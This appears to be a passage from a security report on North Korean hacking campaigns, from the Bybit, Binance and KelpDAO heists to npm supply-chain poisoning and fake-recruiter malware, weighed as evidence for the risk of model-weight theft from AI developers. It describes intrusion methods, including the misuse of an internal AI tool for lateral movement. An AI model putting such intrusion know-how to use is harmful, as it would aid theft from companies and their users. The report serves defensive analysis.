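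On 18 April they flooded an outside data provider with traffic, forcing the verifier to rely on the two altered servers. Those servers reported a transfer that had never happened, and the verifier signed a confirmation. Sixty-five minutes after the flooding began, the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. Meanwhile, the altered servers kept giving correct answers to LayerZero's monitoring tools. As with the broken printer in Dhaka, the people who might have raised the alarm were looking at false or missing information.

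LayerZero's first statement, in April, described two compromised servers. The report a month later added the deceived developer and the stolen session keys. An early incident report can therefore leave out how the intruders got in, sometimes because the victim doesn't yet know.

LayerZero and Kelp still dispute who was to blame. LayerZero stresses that Kelp had changed its bridge from two required verifiers to one, so a single false confirmation was enough for the exploit. Kelp says LayerZero had approved that setting (Miller, 2026, *KelpDAO and LayerZero Dispute Over $292 Million Exploit*). Each has a commercial interest in its version, though both claims could be true. LayerZero now refuses to act as the only verifier on any bridge, which suggests that it considers the old arrangement unsafe.

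The attribution is firmer than Drift's. CrowdStrike and Mandiant blame North Korea with high confidence and TraderTraitor with medium confidence. Independent researchers also traced the attack's funding to addresses linked to earlier payments for TraderTraitor's servers. That money moved before the theft, so the doubt about launderers does not apply.

### What stayed the same, and what changed

| Theft | Whom the thieves deceived first | What they used to approve the transfers | Loss |
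|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | The bank's own staff | Access to its SWIFT system | $81 million of $951 million ordered |
| Ronin, 2022 | An engineer at Sky Mavis | Five of nine validator keys | About $625 million |
| DMM Bitcoin, 2024 | An employee of its wallet supplier | Access gained through the supplier | $308 million |
| Drift, 2026 | Staff working with a supposed trading partner | The Security Council's powers | About $285 million |
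| KelpDAO, 2026 | A developer at LayerZero Labs | False data fed to the only verifier | About $292 million |

In four of the cases, a dated first approach came well before the theft, by about a year at Bangladesh Bank, six months at Drift, two months at DMM Bitcoin and 43 days at KelpDAO. The attackers left the stolen keys at KelpDAO unused for 24 days and were quiet at Bangladesh Bank for most of a year. Some of these delays may have occurred because a small number of operators were running several intrusions and returning to each when they had time. The wrong name typed into the Bangladesh Bank login is consistent with that explanation. The reason for a delay makes little difference to a defender, because the intruder still has access during it.

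The thieves also worked out how each victim approved payments and found the weak point in a different place each time. If the attribution of Drift to AppleJeus is right, more than one North Korean group did this.

The final step was short, requiring only 35 payment orders at Bangladesh Bank and one false confirmation at KelpDAO. The malware in both cases could copy files, but neither theft required taking a large file out of the network. These cases are good evidence that North Korean groups can stay inside a company for weeks and reach the system they need, but not that they could copy terabytes unnoticed.

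The largest change since 2016 is the share of the money the thieves keep. Every dollar from Bangladesh Bank had to pass through other banks, which could question a payment, hold it or return it. If the New York Fed had paid all 35 orders, the theft would have been more than three times the size of Drift or KelpDAO. Blockchain transfers don't pass through a bank that could question a misspelt name, so the larger sums of recent years partly reflect an easier target.

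The hackers also changed how they approached staff. In 2015 they posed as a job applicant and sent nearly identical emails to many people. By 2022 they were posing as employers, and at Drift they spent months building a business relationship. They also began going through their targets' suppliers, Ginco and LayerZero.

The clearest sign of the hackers' greater skill is the defences they got past. Bangladesh Bank had no firewall and used second-hand $10 network switches, a Bangladeshi police official told Das and Spicer. LayerZero required a second login factor on all its applications, and the threat-detection software it ran on the developer's laptop missed the malware. LayerZero has an interest in describing its defences as sound, but two outside security firms contributed to its report. Getting through those defences and then changing running programs in two separate parts of a cloud system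 took much more skill than breaking into Bangladesh Bank had ten years earlier.

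## Case reports: the Bybit theft of 2025 and the Binance theft of 2026

According to the FBI, TraderTraitor stole almost $8 billion from Bybit and Binance combined, about three-fifths of the total in TRM's count. As far as investigators can tell, the thieves did not steal a private key in either case.

### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit, a large exchange based in Dubai, kept a reserve of ether (the coin of the Ethereum blockchain) in a cold wallet, and several people had to approve each transfer from it. It managed the wallet with software from another company, Safe, whose web page shows signers a transaction and passes it to their devices for approval. On 21 February 2025 Bybit's staff used the page for a routine transfer from the cold wallet to a wallet for everyday payments. Thieves instead took about 400,000 ether and a smaller amount of related coins, together worth about $1.5 billion.

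After the theft, Sygnia and Verichains, security firms working for Bybit, examined the signers' computers and gave preliminary findings within a week. Safe examined its own systems with Mandiant and published its findings in March 2025.

According to Safe and Mandiant, intruders broke into a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February. The developer was one of the few staff with high-level access to the company's cloud systems. The laptop ran a software project that contacted a server the intruders controlled. Mandiant suspected that somebody had tricked the developer into downloading the project, but it was gone by the time investigators examined the laptop, so the exact trick is unknown.

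Safe's cloud accounts required a second login factor, and staff had to repeat the check every 12 hours. The intruders stole the developer's session tokens, much like the session keys taken at LayerZero a year later, so the cloud service treated the intruders as the developer. They first used the tokens on 5 February and kept to the developer's working hours. They tried to register their own second-factor device but failed.

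For two weeks the attackers mostly looked around. On 19 February they changed the code of Safe's web page in the cloud storage that hosted it. Any Safe user could now receive the altered page, but the added code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and from one other address, which Sygnia thought probably belonged to the attackers. The page worked normally for other customers, so they noticed nothing.

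When Bybit's staff opened the page two days later, it displayed the transfer they expected but sent a different transaction to their signing devices. Three people approved it. The devices, which store keys and ask the holder to confirm each use, didn't show the transaction in an easily readable form, so the signers relied on the web page to know what they were approving. Their approval replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the thieves, who could then empty the wallet without any more signatures.

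About two minutes after the transaction went through, the intruders restored the clean version of the page. They had also deleted their malware and the command history from the developer's laptop. But the signers' browsers and a public web archive had saved copies of the altered code. Outsiders could therefore inspect the code that deceived the signers, which is rare in these cases.

Bybit's investigators concluded that the attack came through Safe's systems. Their client had an interest in blaming Safe, but Safe's investigators reached the same conclusion against Safe's own interest. The earliest steps on the developer's laptop are less certain because the intruders deleted much of the evidence. Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit itself.

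The thieves stole $1.5 billion from a cold wallet protected by hardware devices and several signers, and the evidence suggests they were never inside the exchange. Keeping the wallet offline did not help, because its owners had to use an online page to spend from it. The intruders also held a developer's credentials for a cloud storage account for 16 days, and AI developers may keep model weights in similar storage. However, the intruders at Safe only had to change a small file, whereas stealing weights would mean copying out a large one.

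### Binance: from a tampered download to the wallet team

Binance published an initial incident report on 3 November 2026, five days after the theft. Most of what is known about events inside its network comes from that report.

The first compromise Binance has identified happened in June. An engineer on its Wallet DevOps team, which runs the systems behind the exchange's wallets, was looking for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), the security team caught this and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.

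UNN's *Through a fake job interview*, which draws on reporting by Fortune, says that the engineer got the tampered copy by clicking on an advertisement instead of using the company's usual channels for software. A person familiar with the incident gave a similar account in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), adding that the advertisement ranked above the genuine tool in search results. Binance evidently had an approved way to get software, but its engineers' computers did not block software from other sources.

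The June compromise may not have been aimed at Binance, because an advertisement can reach anyone who searches for the tool. The thieves might have infected many developers and only then noticed that one of them worked on the wallets of the world's largest exchange. Binance describes a single campaign that began in June, but if the June infection was untargeted, the deliberate operation against Binance may have lasted less than two months instead of five.

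In September someone approached a second engineer through a legitimate job-hunting platform, where he was looking for a new job and his profile mentioned his work at Binance. The contact posed as a project director and arranged two interviews. The Free Press Journal's *How Did Binance Get Hacked?* reports that the first was a live video call with a supposed human resources representative, who shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. The second was over a chat app, with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the video call was with the chief executive instead. In both accounts, the thieves had someone who could pass as an interviewer on camera.

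Near the end of the second interview, the supposed chief executive told the engineer to download a coding assignment onto his work computer. Malicious code in the assignment ran while he set up the project. It replaced part of a genuine developer tool with a malicious copy, contacted a server the attackers controlled and erased evidence of its activity.

Binance's endpoint protection, the security software on staff computers, did not detect the program, which the company called "zero-day malware". "Zero-day" usually refers to a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and Binance has not described such a flaw. Binance may have meant only that the program was new to its security software. That would be less impressive than exploiting an unknown flaw, since security software often fails to recognise newly written programs.

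The method was familiar. Fake job interviews were among the 57 threats that Binance says it stopped in 2026. Michael Barnhart of DTEX told The Straits Times that the company was "just getting barraged". Training staff to recognise fake recruiters probably stops many of these approaches, but it works badly on someone who is looking for a new job, because that person expects messages from strangers and may not want their employer's security team to know about them.

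Binance also had a rule that might have helped. According to UNN, the recruiter used LinkedIn, and a Binance representative said that staff without public-facing jobs are not allowed to have profiles there. The representative would not say whether the engineer had broken the rule.

### The internal AI tool and the deployment token

The infected computer belonged to a software engineer who, as far as Binance's account shows, had no direct control of the wallets. A person familiar with the theft told The Straits Times that only a limited number of engineers had such control. On 20 October the intruders moved laterally, using his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to compromise two of the people they needed, the DevOps engineer from June and another wallet software engineer. They had probably learned whom to look for from the information taken in June.

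Press accounts of the report do not explain what the AI tool was for or how the intruders used it to take control of other engineers' computers. ITPro describes a flaw in the tool, but in the passages that it and other outlets quote, Binance refers only to "compromised internal AI tooling" and to the attackers' use of the tool.

This gap makes it hard to draw a precise lesson. If the tool had a software flaw, repairing it would close the route. The tool may instead have worked as designed, with permission to act on several engineers' machines or accounts, so that an intruder on one employee's computer would gain the same reach. The intruders may also have altered something in the tool so that colleagues who used it ran malicious code. Binance has since rebuilt its wallet systems and the AI tool, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* (2026), but it would probably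 have done so in any of these cases.

Any company that gives its engineers an AI assistant with access to shared systems could have the same problem. AI developers are likely among the heaviest users of such assistants, so this step is a better guide to their risk than anything in the older thefts, although it is a single case and its central detail is missing.

The tool's role has also led to some confusion about whether AI carried out the theft. The dientuungdung.vn article notes that Binance did not conclude that AI made the unauthorised transfers by itself. The intruders used the tool to gain more access. UNN reports that many people at first assumed hackers had used AI to break in, whereas Binance's account describes mainly traditional phishing. Nothing in that account shows an AI system choosing the target or planning the theft. The thieves may still have used AI to write messages or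 malware, for example, but the account contains no evidence of this.

On the DevOps engineer's computer, the intruders found a token that allowed him to deploy containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. Anyone with the token could run a program of their choice inside Binance's systems.

The intruders' discovery of the token is better dated to October than to June. According to the passage of Binance's report that UNN quotes, they found it shortly after taking control of the engineer's machine in October, and Help Net Security gives the same order. The Free Press Journal, citing Fortune, mentions the token in its account of June, which might suggest that they had known about it for months. The October date also explains why the security team's work in June did not prevent the theft. Replacing the laptop and resetting the credentials removed what the intruders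 had, but the engineer still needed the power to deploy containers for the job.

The intruders then waited nine days. On 29 October they used credentials stolen from the DevOps engineer to log in to the second wallet engineer's computer, deployed a container and ran a malicious script. According to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*, this gave them access to Binance's internal signing service. They could now send coins from the exchange's hot wallets without using its normal withdrawal process.

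This is the step closest to what a weight thief would need to do. The servers that run a model have to load its weights, so someone who can start a program on those servers may be able to read the weights too, depending on how the developer has limited what each program can access. Binance's signing service evidently accepted requests from a program that should not have been able to make them, but Binance has not said publicly what checks the service applied.

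### Why coins kept leaving after Binance halted withdrawals

Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування* gives the most exact timeline of the Binance theft. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five hot wallets sent 233.46 million XRP, a widely traded coin, to an address the attackers controlled. More transfers followed on the Solana and Optimism blockchains. The large transfers set off an internal alert, and Binance began to investigate. At about the same time, another hot wallet sent the attackers 18,270 bitcoin.

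Those coins were worth about $1.4 billion, or 22 per cent of the whole loss, at bitcoin's low of $76,368 after the theft. Binance's monitoring alerted staff to the theft within minutes, but the thieves needed only minutes, and people need time to work out what an alert means.

On the Ethereum blockchain, the attackers then used EIP-7702, a feature that lets an account's owner sign a permission for a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, to act for the account without the private key. They had the signing service sign permissions for a smart contract they controlled to act for a Binance hot wallet.

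Binance halted withdrawals to limit the losses, but this did not stop the thieves, whose transfers had never gone through the withdrawal process. The company also switched off its hot wallet services, but by then the blockchain had recorded the permissions, so the thieves' program could keep moving coins without any further approval from Binance.

To end the transfers, Binance had to send new transactions that cancelled the permissions. Finance.ua reports that this took extra time because Binance's staff had to design a special procedure. The company had apparently not prepared for anyone misusing these permissions, although its own signing service could approve them.

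The blockchain recorded the last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, at 23:56 UTC, three hours and 51 minutes after the first. The thieves had sent it earlier, and it had been waiting for confirmation. Help Net Security reports that it went through after Binance cleared the permission from the wallet on 30 October, while Finance.ua's timing puts it a few minutes before midnight on 29 October. The difference may come from time zones.

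That last transfer was worth about $6.5 million at ether's lower price after the theft, or around 0.1% of the total. TRM Labs, quoted in The News International's *Binance confirms advanced EIP-7702 exploits and compromised DevOps laptop*, found that most of the money left within about 20 minutes. A faster cancellation would therefore have prevented only a small part of the loss, even though the thieves were still receiving coins nearly four hours after they began. To prevent most of it, Binance would have needed a limit that automatically stopped large transfers in the first few minutes.

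A false alarm from an automatic limit would lock out real customers. Binance kept withdrawals closed for about two days. In the first nine and a half hours after it began to reopen them, customers withdrew $4.65 billion and deposited about $1 billion, according to The Block's *Binance* (2026). An exchange that froze payments by mistake might face a similar rush to withdraw, which may help explain why exchanges have been slow to install the circuit breakers that Alexander asked about.

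### How much of Binance's account outsiders can check

Binance's account of the theft changed in the first week. ITPro reports that the company initially thought the intruders might have compromised a single developer's laptop. The report of 3 November described three engineers and two separate ways in. The first version was incomplete and came from people still dealing with the theft, and the second may be incomplete too. Binance said its investigation was continuing and that independent experts would review the findings.

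Blockchain records support the account of the theft itself. TRM traced the outflow on ten blockchains, and its total is close to the company's. The records do not show what happened on the engineers' computers, how the AI tool worked or why the signing service accepted the requests.

Binance had an incentive to use words like "sophisticated" and "zero-day", which make the loss look less like carelessness. But it also admitted that its security software missed the malware, that a powerful token was stored on an engineer's laptop, and that an intruder it had already caught once came back through the same engineer. These admissions are the most credible parts of its account because it had little reason to invent them. Its explanation of why the defences failed should be treated with more caution.

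Bulusu (2026), in *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, reported on 24 November that Binance had hired three established security firms, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains. Two of them worked on the Bybit case, so those two can compare the methods directly. But Binance hired all three to review its security procedures, which is not quite the same as retesting its account of the theft. As in the Bybit case, the victim is also paying the investigators. Safe's separate inquiry provided a check on Bybit's investigators, but the thieves entered Binance's own systems, so no other company is in the same position to publish a competing account.

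### Which controls held, and how long the intruders had

| | Bybit, 2025 | Binance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What held | Keys stayed on the signers' devices. Safe's login rules stopped the intruders from adding a device of their own. Bybit's other cold wallets were untouched. | The security team caught the June download. Keys apparently stayed secret. Most of the exchange's reserves were untouched. |
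| What failed | Safe missed the intruders on the laptop and the change to its web page. Stolen sessions worked in place of a login. Signers could not read what they were approving. | Endpoint protection missed the September malware. The AI tool led to other engineers' machines. A laptop held a deployment token. The signing service accepted the thieves' requests. |
| Time inside | 17 days at Safe, from 4 to 21 February | Probably four to eight weeks after the fake interviews, including nine days in control of wallet engineers' machines |

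The Block estimates that Binance lost about 4.4 per cent of its reserves, the smallest share in any exchange hack for which it could make an estimate. The thieves drained hot wallets but did not get the rest of the reserves, probably because Binance kept most of them in wallets that the signing service could not spend from. These figures only partly support the criticism by Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security, who told ITPro that good security means "segmenting and spreading your assets" and that Binance had failed to do it.

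Salsi's point applies better to the signing service. A single break-in gave the thieves access to hot wallets on several blockchains, so dividing the coins among those wallets did little to limit the loss. Binance says it has since strengthened the risk controls on its wallet services, which suggests it found them too weak. Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) adds that the company has revoked the affected engineers' credentials and tokens. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports stricter controls on staff devices and wider use of AI to spot unusual behaviour.

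The intruders' stay at Binance is harder to measure than the one at Safe because the report gives the month of the fake interviews but not the day. If the engineer ran the coding assignment in September, the thieves had between 29 and 58 days before the theft. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) describes months of preparation, but Binance replaced the June laptop, and nothing published shows that the intruders stayed inside its network over the summer. The five months from the first infection to the theft are therefore longer than the intruders' actual dwell time, as with the "year inside the bank" in Bangladesh.

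In both cases the intruders had access to the systems they used in the theft for only a short time. They altered Safe's page two days before the Bybit theft, and they had the Binance wallet engineers' machines for nine days. Neither company noticed during that time. Longer intrusions at other victims suggest that these intruders could have stayed longer if they had needed to.

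## Case reports: poisoned software, fake recruiters and hired staff

The Bybit thieves got in through a supplier and the Binance thieves through a fake job interview. North Korean groups have used both methods against many other companies, and they also get their own people hired under false names. Most of these operations brought in far less money than the big heists, but they are better evidence of how widely North Korean hackers can get into technology companies. In March 2026, malicious code from one of these operations ran inside an automated process at OpenAI.

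### How one supplier leads to many customers

Companies buy programs from vendors, and their engineers build other programs partly from free packages that strangers maintain. Computers often install new versions of both automatically. An intruder who alters the software at its source can therefore run code at every company that installs the altered version, without deceiving anyone there.

Vendors sign their releases with a digital certificate, and customers' computers check the signature. The check confirms only who issued the software. Intruders who get into a vendor's build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished program, can have their own code signed along with the rest.

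The more customers an attacker infects, the more likely one of them is to notice the malware. North Korean groups have handled this trade-off in very different ways.

### 3CX, 2023: one poisoned program leads to another

3CX makes phone software for businesses. According to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, the intrusion began in 2022, when an employee installed the trading program X_TRADER on a personal computer. The program came from the website of its maker, Trading Technologies, which had reportedly retired it in 2020 but still offered it for download. The installer contained malware and carried a valid Trading Technologies certificate.

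The intruders stole the employee's 3CX login from the personal computer. Two days after infecting that computer, they used the login to enter the company's network through its VPN, the encrypted connection that lets staff work from outside the office. They collected more credentials as they moved from machine to machine, and eventually controlled the build systems for both the Windows and Mac versions of 3CX's program.

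The 3CX attack was the first publicly reported case of one supply-chain intrusion leading to another, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods. 3CX had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users, but the malware affected only some of their systems. The intruders then concentrated on defence and cryptocurrency companies.

Trading Technologies rejected the supply-chain label. In Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*, its spokesperson pointed out that the company had never supplied software to 3CX. Although the company was defending its reputation, its objection is useful to defenders. 3CX could have reviewed every one of its suppliers without ever looking at X_TRADER, because an employee had installed it on a computer that 3CX did not manage.

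The intruders were patient, though it is unclear how long their operation lasted. Axios' *North Korea-linked 3CX supply chain attack was actually two attacks* (2023) mentions an earlier Google finding that a North Korean group had compromised the Trading Technologies website in February 2022. If that was the same operation, it ran for about 14 months before Mandiant told Trading Technologies about the tainted program on 11 April 2023.

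Mandiant attributed the 3CX attack to North Korea with high confidence. MITRE associates the group with AppleJeus, the name Drift's team also used for those who robbed it three years later. The motive at 3CX is less clear than in the coin thefts. Ben Read of Mandiant told Zero Day that investigators had not yet seen the intruders make money directly from the intrusions.

The intruders moved from one home computer to two build systems, and someone stealing model weights would need to move through a network in the same way. As at Safe, though, the intruders then only had to change some code, and 3CX's account describes no theft of large files.

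### JumpCloud, 2023: a handful of chosen customers

JumpCloud sells software that companies use to manage their staff's accounts and devices, and to send commands to those devices. Its security chief describes the intrusion in *Incident Details* (Phan, 2023). The attackers deceived someone with a targeted email on 22 June 2023, and JumpCloud noticed unusual activity on an internal system five days later. It replaced credentials, rebuilt part of its infrastructure and saw no sign that the intruders had reached any customers.

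On 5 July JumpCloud found that the intruders had inserted data into the command feature for a small number of customers, and it replaced every administrator's access keys that night. Phan does not say whether the intruders sent their commands before or after the first clean-up. Either way, the company's first conclusion was too optimistic, as Binance's was when it replaced an engineer's laptop in June 2026.

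The intruders affected fewer than five of the more than 200,000 organisations that used JumpCloud, and fewer than ten devices. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Mandiant thinks the group is probably TraderTraitor, while CrowdStrike, which JumpCloud hired to investigate, identifies it as another subgroup of Lazarus. TechTarget reports that the intruders looked for passwords stored on Macs and for information about executives and internal security teams.

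TraderTraitor was just as selective with the web page it altered to rob Bybit. An AI developer that was one of a few chosen targets could not count on other customers to warn it and might have to find the intrusion itself.

### Axios, 2026: three hours on a public registry

Axios, a free software package unrelated to the news site, lets programs request data over the web. Developers download it about 100 million times a week from npm, a public registry of such packages. On 31 March 2026 attackers used the account of the package's main maintainer, Jason Saayman, to publish two poisoned versions.

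Solar Designer (2026), in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, copied Saayman's own detailed account to a security mailing list. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted him and invited him to a workspace on Slack, a chat service. The workspace had the company's branding, channels with links to posts, and profiles of supposed staff and of other software maintainers. The attackers then held a video meeting in which several people seemed to take part. Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date, and he installed a program to fix it, which gave the attackers control of the machine.

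On 30 March the attackers published a new package under a different account. The poisoned versions of Axios, released at 00:21 and about 01:00 UTC the next day, made npm install that package too, which put a backdoor on Windows, Mac or Linux computers.

Outsiders spotted the problem at about 01:00 and posted warnings, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. A second maintainer alerted npm at 01:38. According to Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise*, his account had fewer permissions than the stolen one, so he could not shut the attackers out. npm removed the poisoned versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first one appeared.

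At the usual rate, people and machines download Axios about 1.8 million times in three hours. Many of those downloads fetch older versions, so this figure is a poor measure of how many computers ran the malware. Two security firms measured the spread, but only among the systems they could see. Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* found that Axios was present in about 80 per cent of cloud and code environments and that the malicious code ran in 3 per cent of "affected" ones. Wiz doesn't define "affected", but if it means every environment that used Axios, the malware ran in about 2.4 per cent of all the environments that Wiz examined. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* counted at least 135 computers that contacted the attackers' server.

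Google attributes the Axios compromise to UNC1069. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) considers the backdoor an updated version of one the group had used before. Both versions identify themselves to the server in the same unusual way and save files in the same temporary folders. The report also cites servers that overlap with the group's earlier activity. Wiz described the attacker only as unknown.

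| Supplier | Potential reach | Known spread | Group blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3CX, 2023 | More than 600,000 customers | Some customers' systems; later targeting of defence and cryptocurrency firms | UNC4736, associated with AppleJeus |
| JumpCloud, 2023 | More than 200,000 organisations | Fewer than five customers and ten devices | UNC4899, probably TraderTraitor |
| Axios, 2026 | About 100 million downloads a week | 3 per cent of affected environments, according to Wiz | UNC1069 |

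The Axios attack had by far the widest reach, and outsiders detected it in about 40 minutes. A backdoor that security firms are hunting is a poor starting point for a slow theft. It is more useful for quickly stealing passwords and access keys, and Larsen and colleagues warned that secrets stolen in this and other recent supply-chain attacks could lead to further intrusions. North Korea is not the only user of this method. Larsen and colleagues also noted that a different group, which they did not tie to North Korea, had recently poisoned several other software projects, including LiteLLM, which developers use to connect their programs to AI models.

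### How the poisoned version ran at OpenAI

OpenAI was among the organisations that installed the bad release. It disclosed this on 10 April 2026, ten days after the attack, in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026).

OpenAI uses GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, on a company's code. On 31 March, a workflow that helped to sign OpenAI's Mac programs downloaded and ran the poisoned version 1.14.1 of Axios. This did not require anyone at OpenAI to open a file or answer a recruiter.

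The workflow had access to the certificate that marks a Mac program as OpenAI's and to the material needed for notarization, Apple's check of a program before Macs will open it without a warning. Both were used for the ChatGPT desktop app, two versions of the coding tool Codex, and the browser Atlas. An attacker with both could have passed off a malicious program as OpenAI's, a danger covered in Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026).

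The attackers at 3CX were in a stronger position because they controlled the systems that built the product. Someone with only OpenAI's certificate would still have had to persuade people to download a fake app from somewhere else.

OpenAI blamed a configuration error in the workflow. The workflow used a "floating tag", a label that can point to different code over time, instead of one exact version. It also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes a system wait before installing a newly published package. A one-day wait would have kept the poisoned version out, since npm removed it within three hours. Both precautions are easy and well known, which makes the error embarrassing for a company with so much to protect.

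The company concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate. It based this on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate and the order of the steps in the job. It found no evidence that anyone had reached user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. Passwords and the keys that customers use to connect to its models were not affected.

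Even so, OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen. It hired an outside forensics firm, replaced the certificate and issued new versions of its Mac programs. It arranged with Apple to block notarization of new software signed with the old certificate, and checked that every past notarization was one it expected. Users had until 8 May to update. OpenAI delayed fully cancelling the old certificate because doing so immediately might have stopped Macs from opening its genuine programs.

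Most of this account rests on OpenAI's own statements, because the company did not publish the forensics firm's findings. Finding "no evidence" of theft also doesn't prove that nothing was stolen. But OpenAI replaced the certificate even though it thought a theft unlikely and the change forced every Mac user to update.

OpenAI's statement does not mention model weights. To reach them from the workflow it describes, an intruder would first have needed a credential that opened another system, then a route to the machines that store or run the models, and then a way to copy out terabytes of data. OpenAI's account gives no sign that UNC1069 obtained even the credential. Automated jobs often run on temporary machines that the service deletes afterwards, which would leave an intruder little time, although OpenAI does not say whether this one did.

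Nothing suggests that UNC1069 was targeting OpenAI either. It poisoned a package that anyone could install, and OpenAI installed it during the three hours when the poisoned version was available. The incident is still evidence that North Korean hackers could get into an AI developer's systems, because a financially motivated group ran code inside a leading developer's release process without targeting it. A group that did target the company could presumably try harder. Thieves can also turn an accidental infection into a deliberate operation once they see whom they have infected, as may have happened at Binance.

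### Fake recruiters on a mass scale

The fake interview that gave hackers a way into Binance was a careful version of a method North Korean hackers use on a large scale. In September 2026, seven agencies from the United States, Japan, Australia and Germany issued a joint warning about a group they call WaterPlum, better known as Contagious Interview. According to VOA's *How North Korea turns job interviews into cyber traps*, members of the group pose as recruiters, often for real AI and cryptocurrency companies, and contact developers through job sites, social media and freelance platforms. They ask the applicant to run a file, either as a coding test or to fix a supposed fault in the video call.

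The malware searches the computer for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and identity documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m* describes one version that hides in a blockchain project and starts as soon as the developer tells the code editor to trust the project's folder. The agencies advise opening unknown projects in the editor's restricted mode.

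Between about December 2025 and July 2026, the group infected at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries. It took funds or login details from more than 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets and sent at least $10.7 million in coins to North Korea, or about $360 per infected device and $1,500 per wallet. The Binance theft brought in nearly 600 times as much as the whole campaign.

These figures suggest that the operation goes after whatever money it finds on a developer's own computer. The agencies are also worried about the developers' employers, and ITPro's *Freelance tech pros beware* quotes their warning that infections can lead to "espionage, intellectual property theft" and movement through corporate networks. The agencies do not say how often the group has done this.

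These infections offer a way into victims' employers, even if the group seldom uses it. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea used job interviews to deploy malware on 30,000 devices* reports that the malware can stay on a computer for months after the interview, so a victim may carry it into a new job. Intruders got into 3CX through one infected home computer. If one in 10,000 of the infected devices (an invented figure) belonged to someone with a login at a frontier AI developer, that would be three devices. The group would still have to notice those three among the 30,000 and have the skill and patience to use them.

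The people best placed to use them may work for a different organisation. Japan's police and the FBI believe that WaterPlum and some of the overseas IT workers operate under the 313 General Bureau, part of the ruling party's Munitions Industry Department. TraderTraitor belongs to the intelligence bureau. The two organisations may trade access, just as units share tools, but the agencies' warning gives no example of WaterPlum giving TraderTraitor access to a victim.

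Commercial AI tools have made this kind of work easier. Expel's study of the cluster it named HexagonalRodent describes low-skilled operators who relied on them. *Joint Advisory Ties North Korean 'WaterPlum' Group to 30,000 Infected Devices*, a weaker source from the Computer Crime Research Center, reports that WaterPlum members used AI to swap faces in video interviews. Saayman wrote that the people who deceived him had "cloned" the likeness of a company's founder, but he did not say whether they used AI.

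AI helps most with the parts of an attack that need fluent messages, convincing websites and routine code. It lets less skilled operators approach more people, which raises their chance of breaking in somewhere. The HexagonalRodent case provides little evidence about whether AI would help a skilled team with later steps, such as finding weights inside a well-defended company.

The study also bears on North Korea's motive for stealing a model. If operators of limited skill already get useful help from commercial tools, the country has less need to steal one. But the companies behind those tools can close accounts, so how much a stolen model would add depends partly on how well they keep North Korean operators out.

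### Hired staff: a scheme for earning salaries

North Korea also places thousands of IT workers in foreign companies as remote employees. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public notice of 13 October, describes the scheme. The workers apply under stolen or invented identities, and the employer posts a laptop to an address in the country where the worker claims to live. A paid helper there keeps the laptop running at home, often along with several others, while the worker controls it from abroad. Investigators call such a home a laptop farm. The North Korean government receives an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of the revenue.

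On the same day, the US Justice Department announced charges against 14 people. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) reports that two of them were Americans accused of helping workers get jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and about July 2025. The scheme earned about $3 million. In September, FBI agents had searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices, or between four and five per farm. This fits the FBI's observation that the workers now spread their laptops over more homes to limit the damage from a raid.

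Volz, in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*, calls ten of the other defendants North Koreans based in China, while National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* calls them Chinese nationals. Volz's description fits the indictment better, since prosecutors say North Korean workers carried out the fraud.

The scheme makes little from any one employer, about $43,000 per company over more than six years in the Ohio indictment. It can raise large sums only if the workers hold a great many jobs. CrowdStrike told Volz that it found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026 and that these were probably a small share of the total. Tom's Hardware reports that the scheme brings in $500 million a year but does not explain where the estimate comes from.

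The workers' methods also suggest that wages are their main aim. Some now hire freelancers in Pakistan, India, Nigeria and nearby countries to do the work for a fraction of the salary, which lets them hold more jobs at once. A spy service seeking a company's secrets would be unlikely to give the job to a freelancer who knew nothing of the plan. Researchers have also found suspected North Korean workers in sales, marketing and healthcare as well as IT, according to Help Net Security.

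### What hired workers take besides their pay

The FBI notice says these workers "almost always exfiltrate data". It explains that most of them have to record their screens so that their managers can check their daily work, and the recordings end up on the workers' own devices. Any source code or internal document they open may therefore leave the company, even if nobody in Pyongyang ever looks at it.

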